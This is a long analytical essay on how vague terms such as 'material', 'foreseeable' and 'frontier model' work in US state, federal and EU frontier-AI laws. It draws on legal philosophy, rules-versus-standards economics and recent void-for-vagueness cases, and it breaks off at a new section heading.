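# Vague Terms and Accumulating Qualifiers in Legal Definitions of Frontier AI and Safety Duties

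## What legal definitions of frontier AI have to do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. "Frontier AI" is the common name for the most capable general AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and several American state capitals have tried to write rules that cover these models but not the rest of the software industry. All of them have had to rely on definitions that, like California's, combine numbers with adjectives such as "foreseeable" and "material".

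Two careful readers of SB 53's phrase can disagree about what it covers. Suppose a developer's testers conclude that a new model could help a trained biologist past one difficult step in growing a pathogen, and they put the chance that somebody uses it to kill more than 50 people at one in a thousand. One reader thinks that risk is material. Another accepts the same estimate and takes "material" in the same sense, but would call a risk material only at one in a hundred or more. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the model. Philosophers and lawyers call a term with such borderline cases vague. The act's list of definitions does not settle the matter, because it has no entry for "foreseeable" or "material", as shown in AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

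Published summaries of the definition also differ. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, presents it as a list of alternatives: the model could contribute to mass casualties, give expert help with a weapon, or evade its developer's control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes a risk that a model's development or use "will result in" the deaths. In the enacted text, large-scale harm must be combined with one of the listed kinds of conduct, and the model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. A model that evaded its developer's control with no prospect of hurting anyone would therefore meet the first summary's definition but not the statute's. Readers can correct these errors by checking the text, so they matter less than the disagreement over one in a thousand, which the text cannot resolve. Broadband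 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), reporting on a federal draft with the same figures, called the definition precise, which is true of the figures at least.

### Scope, harm and duty

Definitions in these laws serve three purposes. Definitions of scope determine which models and companies the law covers. Definitions of harm determine which risks and events count. Definitions of duty determine what a covered company has to do about them, and how well.

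Nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products belong to it, and "frontier model" has no self-evident meaning, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. A company unsure whether a rule covers it may spend money on compliance the law doesn't require, or break the law unintentionally. SB 53 applies one test to the model, based on the amount of computation used to train it, and another to the company, based on revenue. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

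Federal proposals set different thresholds for companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, puts a developer in its "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in specified spending, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two lead sponsors. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own framework in June 2026. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million *or* whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Because Anthropic's test requires only one of the two, a developer of such models with a research budget above $1 billion but almost no sales would meet it but fall outside the House bill's large tier.

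Harm definitions cover risks, which a developer must assess in advance, and events, which it must report afterwards. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows 72 hours, starting when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains. The shorter deadline makes New York's law stricter for undisputed incidents. But under either law, a company that can defend a narrow reading of the definition of an incident does not have to report events that fall outside that reading.

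Duty definitions are often the least noticed of the three, because they can look like administrative detail. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and to update it "as appropriate". The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a standard of success, under which "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" are those adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Applying that standard requires someone to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance of disaster, with no common unit for comparing them.

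The definitions are also nested. In SB 53, a framework is a set of protocols about catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a risk from a frontier model. An adjective attached to "risk" therefore narrows several provisions: the contents of the framework, the regular summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, two of the four kinds of reportable incident, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An adjective attached to "model" would affect even more provisions. SB 53 uses "material" to qualify scope, harm and duty. "Material modifications" to a model add to its training total, a risk must be "material", and a developer may not make a "materially false" statement.

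How much an adjective matters also depends on what the law attaches to it. In California, a finding of foreseeable and material risk leads to assessment, mitigation and disclosure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026. Under that draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The draft uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but replaces "material" with "imminent". Its definition limits a power to stop a model, which the Commerce Department could use only by petitioning a federal court.

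An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, described that draft as giving the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". The journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, countered that it would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Both descriptions can be true, because the draft creates an express power and also bars every other federal agency or official from suspending a model. Its net effect depends on how often a court would find a risk imminent.

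### Training compute and FLOP

The American texts mostly define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Computers run a vast quantity of text and other data through the model and adjust the parameters after each batch, and nearly all of that work consists of multiplications and additions. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one such step on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.)

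Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token. The correction step that follows takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, and 17 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. This is just over the threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that much computation would take one chip more than 3,000 years and ten thousand chips, running continuously, about four months.

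Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that it is a proxy for a proxy, since compute stands in for capability and capability for risk. A law that sets a compute threshold must also define which compute counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications". Two engineers with the same logs could disagree about what belongs in the last category, though in most cases the compute involved would be too small to move the total across the threshold.

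### Who can change a definition

A statutory definition is part of a law passed by a legislature, and only the legislature can amend it. A regulatory definition is part of a rule issued by a government agency, normally under authority given by a statute. The agency can revise its own definition but cannot override the statute's. Many regimes use both, with a broad term in the statute and a detailed version from the agency. A legislature can also expressly let an agency decide what a statutory term covers. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one.

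Agencies move faster than Congress, but still slowly. To issue a binding rule, a federal agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier collect estimates from several agencies of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration's internal average is three and a half years. An agency may skip some or all of these steps for "good cause", such as an emergency, and Congress can write a quicker procedure into the law.

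Courts have a part as well, and a dispute over electric motors shows how it has changed. A federal energy law covers "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a definition that took in motors of up to 3 horsepower, and a manufacturers' association sued, on the ground that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous on the point and the department's reading reasonable. Under the doctrine of the time, *Chevron* deference, that was enough for the department to win. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court today would compare the two readings and choose the better one itself, unless Congress had given the department authority to define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* draws the lesson for AI: a federal statute that leaves its key terms loose, and names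 nobody to fill them in, now invites more lawsuits and more cautious agencies. (*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies and federal statutes, so it bears on the FRONTIER Act and not directly on SB 53.)

Drafters of frontier AI rules have divided this power in different ways. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for its reporting rules and keep them up to date. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 but kept a $100 million cost floor fixed in the statute.

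Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend changes. The review list omits "catastrophic risk", so California will check its numerical thresholds annually but not the adjectives in its definitions. This seems backwards if careful readers disagree mainly about the adjectives. The likely reason is that people expect compute figures to become outdated quickly.

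### The instruments and their status

The table lists the main texts as they stood at the start of December 2026, with one key term from each and that term's function.

| Instrument | Year | Status in December 2026 | Key term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 2023 | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | "dual-use foundation model" (scope) |
| AI Act (EU) | 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (scope) |
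| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | "covered model" (scope) |
| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | In force since January 2026 | "catastrophic risk" (harm) |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2026 (final version) | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; registration open | "critical safety incident" (harm) |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | independent audit (duty) |
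| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 2026 | Introduced in July; a lead sponsor is rewriting it | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" (duty) |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 2026 | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised changes | "imminent enumerated risk" (harm) |

The three state laws are similar but impose some different duties. Illinois roughly follows the California model but adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. From January, the largest developers will therefore have to comply with three overlapping laws.

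The federal entries are less settled. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws in its own draft was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of five rules for future legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he now wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to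 go further.

Trahan has moved the same way. The July bill would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Her November 19 outline would preserve any state law that is more protective than the federal one, though she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress adopts that approach, someone will have to decide which definitions are more protective. That is easy when a state law has a lower casualty figure, but harder when the state law covers "material" risks and the federal one covers "imminent" risks, because a remote but enormous danger might count only under the state law and a small, immediate one only under the federal law.

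## Vagueness, ambiguity and open texture in law

People call legal wording "vague" for several different reasons, and a drafter who wants to repair it needs to know which one applies.

A term is *vague* when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Executive Order 14110 covered models that could endanger security by, among other things, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a model cut the time a novice needs from 18 months to 12, two officials could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether it had lowered the barrier "substantially".

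A term is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings. "Operation", the unit in which American laws count training compute, is an example. Modern chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which an engineer could call one operation or two. Both meanings are precise. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations if each step counts as two, and half that if it counts as one, so the choice decides whether the model crosses California's threshold. Engineers normally count two, and a legislature could specify the count in one sentence.

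A *general* term covers many different things. The phrase "a model trained with more than 10^26 operations" could cover a chatbot, a system that designs proteins and a controller for robots. It is very general but hardly vague. Generality lets a short statute govern many cases, and writers who praise vagueness are sometimes praising generality instead.

*Open texture* is the possibility that a term that is clear today will fail to settle an unforeseen case. "Training" looks clear when developers build each model in one long computation, but engineers can also make a new model by averaging the parameters of several finished ones, which takes almost no arithmetic. A drafter who had never heard of this technique would have had no reason to specify whether the new model's training compute includes all the compute used to train the original models.

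### The sorites argument

Vagueness produces the sorites puzzle, known since ancient Greece and named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but if that were always true, a single grain would be a heap.

The same argument works on a law that covers any "highly capable model". Imagine a developer who trains such a model on ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, and saves a copy every hour. Each hour adds 3.6 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations yields about 2,830 copies. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

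1. The last copy is highly capable.
2. If any copy is highly capable, so is the copy from one hour earlier.
3. Therefore the first copy is highly capable.

The first premise is hard to deny, since the finished model is one of the best in the world. The second seems safe too, because no test would reliably detect the difference made by one hour in 2,830. But anyone who accepts both must apply the second premise to the last copy, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first, which has had one hour of training and produces gibberish.

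Most philosophers reject the second premise, but they disagree about why. Epistemicists hold that the model became highly capable at an exact hour, but that nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists hold that the line could acceptably be drawn at many different hours. The second premise fails wherever the line is drawn, though no single hour is the only acceptable place to draw it. Others treat truth as a matter of degree, so that each step back is slightly less than fully true and the shortfalls add up. A judge has to classify the copy from hour 2,000 but can't use any of these answers to do it.

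A legislature can stop the argument by replacing "highly capable" with "trained with more than 10^26 operations". The second premise then fails at an identifiable point, since the copy from hour 2,777 is just under the threshold and the next one is just over. The count itself can still be disputed. If a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation, no copy crosses the threshold. The formula that gives 1.02 × 10^26 for the finished run is also an approximation, and its error could easily exceed the 2 percent by which the run passes the threshold. A threshold on test scores would have similar problems, because a model's score depends on how many attempts and which software tools the testers allow.

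These disputes are mostly preferable, because a model far from the threshold stays on the same side of it whichever counting method is used. The drawback of a numerical threshold is that the copies from hours 2,777 and 2,778 fall on different sides of it, although they are equally dangerous.

### Hart and Waismann

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave lawyers their standard picture of such terms, first in a 1958 article and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park has a core of settled meaning, which includes an ordinary car, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that in the penumbra the wording does not settle the answer, so the judge has to choose. A law on "highly capable models" would also have a core and a penumbra. It would plainly cover the strongest system on the market and exclude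 a spam filter, and a court could decide both cases without any theory of capability.

Lon Fuller, Hart's main opponent in that debate, replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to cover memorials. Numerical rules have the same problem. A public institute that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model solely to study how such models fail, and never let anyone else use it, would be over the threshold even though its work has little to do with the threshold's purpose.

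Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Our present concept of gold does not settle the question. He described open texture as the possibility of vagueness. More exact definitions can reduce vagueness, but no definition can cover every unforeseen case. Hart used the phrase more loosely, to include ordinary penumbral doubt. Waismann's distinction helps in AI law because the two problems have different remedies. Drafters can address vagueness by drawing a sharper line, but to address open texture they must give someone the power to revise the term when an unforeseen case arises.

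### Whether vagueness is useful

Cases like hour 2,777 lead some legal philosophers to defend vagueness. Timothy Endicott, in *The Value of Vagueness* (2005), argues that precise rules are often arbitrary in their own way. English law makes it a crime to abandon a child in a way likely to cause "unnecessary suffering". A statute that instead fixed an age and a number of minutes would punish some harmless absences and permit some cruel ones.

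Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) responds to the objection that vague laws fail to guide people. Waldron argues that a law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed does guide them, because it makes them think about the traffic, the road and the weather. By the same reasoning, a duty to manage catastrophic risk appropriately would make a developer's engineers think about their own model, which they know better than any legislator does. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because drivers are exposed to the danger they create and answer to jurors who also drive, while a developer has a commercial reason to find its own precautions appropriate and few outsiders can check.

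Roy Sorensen takes the opposite side in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001). He argues that legislators have reason to delegate hard questions to judges, as defenders of vague wording say it lets them do, only if the judges can find the answers. A court with more time, evidence or expertise can resolve cases that are borderline only relative to the means at hand. In an absolute borderline case there is no answer to find, and a judge who must give a verdict has to pretend that it came from the law.

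Sorensen's distinction is useful for reading AI statutes, even for people who reject his conclusion. Experts could help a court decide whether a safeguard would stop a determined user. But once everyone accepts that the chance of mass death is one in a thousand, experts can't help the court decide whether that chance is "material", and the court would be making policy. It could still be worthwhile for a court to do this, since somebody has to, but the case for it can't rest on the court knowing more than others.

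Hrafn Asgeirsson, in *On the Instrumental Value of Vagueness in the Law* (2015), argues that Endicott and Waldron credit vagueness with benefits that have another source. Words such as "neglect" and "reasonable" combine several considerations with no fixed way to weigh them against each other, which lets the words fit varied circumstances. Borderline cases are a side effect. "Highly capable" is a word of this kind, because one model may excel at biology and write poor software while another does the reverse. "Material", in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, combines far fewer considerations. The act already fixes the size of the harm, so the word mainly leaves open how likely the harm must be. If Asgeirsson is right, a legislature would lose less by replacing "material" with a probability than by replacing "reasonable" with a checklist. However, nobody has a reliable way to estimate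 the probability of a disaster with no precedent, and developers have no logs that would settle a dispute about it.

Lawmakers can also have reasons for loose wording that are unrelated to how well it fits the facts, which David Lanius examines in *Strategic Indeterminacy in the Law* (2019). Two factions that could never agree on a probability may both vote for "material", each expecting a court or an agency to read it their way, and neither has to take responsibility for the eventual number. This benefits the legislators, but it benefits the public only if a law with an unsettled term is better than no law.

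### Rules and standards

Economists of law compare rules and standards by their costs. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance, but leave the content of a standard, such as "drive reasonably", for whoever applies it to decide. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) begins by observing that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the problem and settle the answer beforehand, while a standard costs more to apply, because everyone who wants to obey it, and every court that enforces it, has to work out the answer again.

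A simple version of the comparison uses four quantities. Let W be the cost of writing and A the cost of each application, with the subscripts r for a rule and s for a standard. Over n applications the rule costs W_r + nA_r and the standard costs W_s + nA_s. The rule is cheaper when

n > (W_r − W_s) / (A_s − A_r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs $10 million to write and the standard $1 million, and that each application costs $50,000 under the rule and $350,000 under the standard. The break-even point is 9,000,000 / 300,000, or 30 applications. Every time somebody consults a lawyer about what to do counts as an application, so applications far outnumber lawsuits. The break-even point is higher when cases vary. If they fall into five kinds and each needs its own $10 million rule, the five rules cost $49 million more to write than the standard, and the break-even point rises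 to about 163 applications. Rapid change has a similar effect, because the cost of writing a rule that is obsolete in two years has to be recovered from only two years of cases.

Frontier AI laws impose their heaviest duties on a handful of companies. If six developers each released four major models a year, they would face 24 decisions about how to manage a new model's risks, and the models would differ from each other and from last year's. On these invented figures, there are too few decisions to justify detailed rules. Far more companies need to know whether a law covers them, the question is the same for each, and most want to find out cheaply. Kaplow's argument therefore supports roughly the division in SB 53, which uses numbers to define scope and looser wording for duties.

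Two things weaken the case for standards here. First, Kaplow notes that a standard can become something like a rule as courts decide cases and others rely on the precedents, but six companies that rarely go to court will not generate many precedents. "Appropriate" could therefore stay as open in ten years as it is now. Second, the formula counts the costs of writing and applying the law but not the cost of mistakes. Kaplow also considers how people behave under each kind of law, which may matter more than legal fees for frontier AI. On the figures above, a clear rule that prevented a single billion-dollar accident would repay its drafting cost a hundred times over. But in a young field, there is a serious possibility that the rule would require the wrong precaution and prevent nothing.

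### The void-for-vagueness doctrine

In the United States, a law can be too vague to be constitutional. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have drawn two requirements from this. A law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and it must give officials enough guidance that they can't enforce it arbitrarily. The second requirement limits how much decision-making a law can delegate through vague terms, which defenders of vagueness see as one of its benefits.

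Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), about an Illinois village that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop sued before the village had enforced the ordinance, and the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. The Court reasoned that economic rules usually have a narrower subject, that it could expect businesses to read the law before they act, and that businesses can often ask the regulator what the law means. It also allowed more vagueness where the penalties are civil and where the law punishes only knowing violations. It called for a stricter test where a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech.

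In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as unconstitutionally vague. The law imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain people caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under the Court's precedents, judges had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine the ordinary case of the crime, estimate its risk and then decide whether the risk was serious enough. The Court had already tried four times to interpret the clause. Justice Scalia's opinion said the clause was too vague because it combined uncertainty about how to measure a crime's risk with uncertainty about how much risk was enough. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause about "substantial risk" that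 the government had used to try to deport a lawful permanent resident.

SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" has both of the uncertainties Scalia identified, but it would probably survive a vagueness challenge. *Johnson* expressly left alone the many laws that apply terms like "substantial risk" to real conduct, and SB 53 concerns the risk from an actual model, not from an imagined ordinary one. Its penalties are also civil, and the companies it regulates most heavily have lawyers to help them comply. Courts may not remain lenient towards civil laws, however. Justice Gorsuch, whose vote decided *Dimaya*, questioned that leniency in a separate opinion, arguing that civil penalties are now often harsher than criminal ones.

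### Challenges to AI laws

xAI brought the first substantial test of the doctrine on an AI transparency law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build a generative AI system, but it does not say how detailed the summary must be (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction in January 2026, arguing partly that the law was too vague (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

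In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled against xAI in its challenge to California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but the statute follows it with a list of twelve topics, including the sources of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, and the judge replied that a law can be clear enough with no list at all. xAI also objected that the act never defines "dataset", though its own complaint used the word without difficulty. Another objection concerned ambiguity more than vagueness: the act refers in some places to "training" data and in others to data used in "development". Bernal left that question until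 the parties could bring evidence of what the legislature meant and how the industry uses the words.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries by then, and Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's as particularly general. If California accepts these summaries, they will largely determine what "high-level" means. The companies that comply first with a vague duty can help define it, which suits them but may serve the public less well.

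xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on November 18 the judges appeared skeptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The vagueness claim is not the one that most worries supporters of other AI laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could undo disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while a ruling on vagueness would probably be confined to AB 2013.

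The more instructive decision for frontier AI laws may be one about children's privacy, because it depended partly on the word "materially". In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act bars businesses from using children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being, and allows some other uses only in children's "best interests". The Ninth Circuit kept those provisions blocked as too vague. Borderline cases such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" troubled the judges, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warns that the same terms appear in other states' laws on the design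 of services for children.

A lawyer challenging SB 53 would certainly cite the case. But there, "materially" qualified harm to "well-being", which also had no fixed meaning, whereas SB 53 applies "material" to the risk of a harm it defines by deaths and dollar amounts. The ruling was also narrow. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by EPIC, a privacy group that favors such laws, stresses that the panel found only certain terms vague.

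Six months earlier, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the same court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the term "addictive feed" in a different California statute, rejecting the argument that it was pejorative and standardless. The loaded wording did not make the term too vague because the statute defines such a feed by how it works, as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user. An engineer can check that without deciding whether anyone is addicted.

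An Arkansas law required social media platforms to ensure that they did not use "practices to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors, and its examples included "online bots that appear human". A federal court held this requirement void for vagueness, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (2026) describes. The addiction did not have to be to the platform itself. Liability was also strict, so a company could break the law if one child became addicted, even if reasonable care would not have revealed the danger. The court contrasted this with another Arkansas act that punished only negligence. A "reasonable care" qualifier would have helped because, although the term is itself vague, it would have made clear that platforms were not liable for effects nobody could foresee.

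Hawaii's law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had a qualifier of that sort, but Judge Shanlyn Park still held it unconstitutional in January in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. The law banned the reckless distribution of "materially deceptive media" in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Fox News quotes Park's objection that the law did not require actual harm and relied on a risk assessment "based solely on the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency". The risk of arbitrary enforcement was especially worrying because the law regulated political speech. Frontier AI laws also rely on risk instead of actual harm, but an official judging the risk that a model will help someone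 make a pathogen has much less opportunity to favor one party's candidates.

xAI's suit against Colorado attacks a law on AI discrimination. The company argues that "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" are undefined and left to the state's attorney general, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. That is an odd complaint about "algorithmic discrimination", since another of xAI's claims attacks the wording of the statute's definition of it. The court did not have to resolve the point at that stage. Both sides asked it to suspend enforcement, and HR Dive reports that it agreed, with xAI to renew its challenge within 28 days of Colorado's adopting either rules to implement the law or a new statute to replace or amend it.

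## How concepts are stretched: the analysis from the social sciences

A legal term can be clear enough for courts to enforce and still end up covering something its drafters never meant, because people keep applying it to new cases that lack some of the attributes it used to require. Political scientists call this *conceptual stretching*. They began to worry about it around 1970, when scholars were applying words such as "participation" and "pluralism", which had described a few Western countries, to the whole world.

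### Intension and extension

The analysis starts from a distinction in logic between a term's *intension*, the attributes a thing must have to fall under the term, and its *extension*, the things that do fall under it. Under SB 53, a "frontier model" must be a foundation model (roughly, one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) and must have been trained using more than 10^26 operations. These two conditions are the term's intension, and the models that meet both are its extension.

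If E(A) stands for everything that has attribute A, then a term that requires attributes A, B and C has the extension

E(A) ∩ E(B) ∩ E(C)

where ∩ means "the things that belong to both". Requiring a fourth attribute adds another set to the intersection. That can shrink the extension or leave it alone, but it can never enlarge it.

A longer definition is often no narrower, because extra words narrow it only when they add a required attribute. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A system that never adapts also satisfies this phrase, so it excludes nothing. Alternatives joined by "or" widen a definition, since a thing needs to meet only one of them.

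### Sartori's ladder of abstraction

*Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori, 1970) proposes a method for applying concepts to new cases. Sartori arranges related concepts on a ladder, with those that require few attributes and cover many cases at the top. One of his examples, borrowed from the sociologist Neil Smelser, concerns the people who carry out a ruler's or government's decisions. "Civil service" makes sense only where there is a modern state. "Administration" requires less and covers more societies. "Staff" requires so little that it fits almost any political order, so a scholar comparing France with a society that has no state should use "staff".

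Sartori's rule is that a scholar who wants a concept to cover more cases should openly drop some of its defining attributes. Mair (2008) describes this as making concepts lighter so that they can go farther. The wider concept gives less information about each case, but the remaining attributes are as exact as before. A scholar who stretches a concept breaks this rule by applying the old word to new cases and blurring what it requires.

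In discussions of Western democracies, for example, "participation" meant that citizens acted by their own choice, and Sartori regarded it as the opposite of "mobilization", in which the authorities set people in motion. Comparative scholars then used "participation" for both. Their readers would conclude that dictatorships have participation too, but that conclusion would come from the choice of word rather than from evidence. Sartori's check is to ask what a term excludes. He complained that theorists who explained all politics through "groups" never said what was not a group.

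He equally criticized the claim that some difference is "a matter of degree". Two things can differ in degree only once somebody has specified the attribute being compared. The AI Act's phrase "significant generality" doesn't make the attribute clear. It could refer to how many tasks a model can do or to how much those tasks differ from each other. A model that can do a thousand kinds of translation would rank high on the first and low on the second.

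The act's main categories nevertheless form a reasonable ladder if each level describes a system by the model inside it. This adjustment is needed because the act treats a model as a component of a system, so a general-purpose model isn't strictly a kind of AI system.

| Level | What it requires | A case that belongs here and no lower |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs | A program that has learned to find tumors on scans |
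| AI system built on a general-purpose model | The same, and the model has "significant generality" | A shop's chatbot running on a small language model |
| AI system built on a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, and the model is among the most capable or has a comparable impact | A chatbot running on a leading developer's largest model |

If European regulators decided that a protein-design model trained only on biological sequences was dangerous enough to deserve the duties on the bottom level, Sartori's rule would have them move up the ladder by dropping the requirement of generality. They would ask the legislature for a category of "models with high-impact capabilities" and accept whatever other specialized models it covered. It would be quicker to argue that the protein model is "general" because it can design thousands of kinds of protein. But by that reasoning a chess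 program is general too, because it can play from millions of positions, and the word would no longer exclude anything.

The quicker way might be justified once, because legislatures are slow and the protein model already exists. But later users of the term would have to work out from the regulators' past decisions that "general-purpose" no longer requires what the text appears to require.

### Concepts with no common attribute

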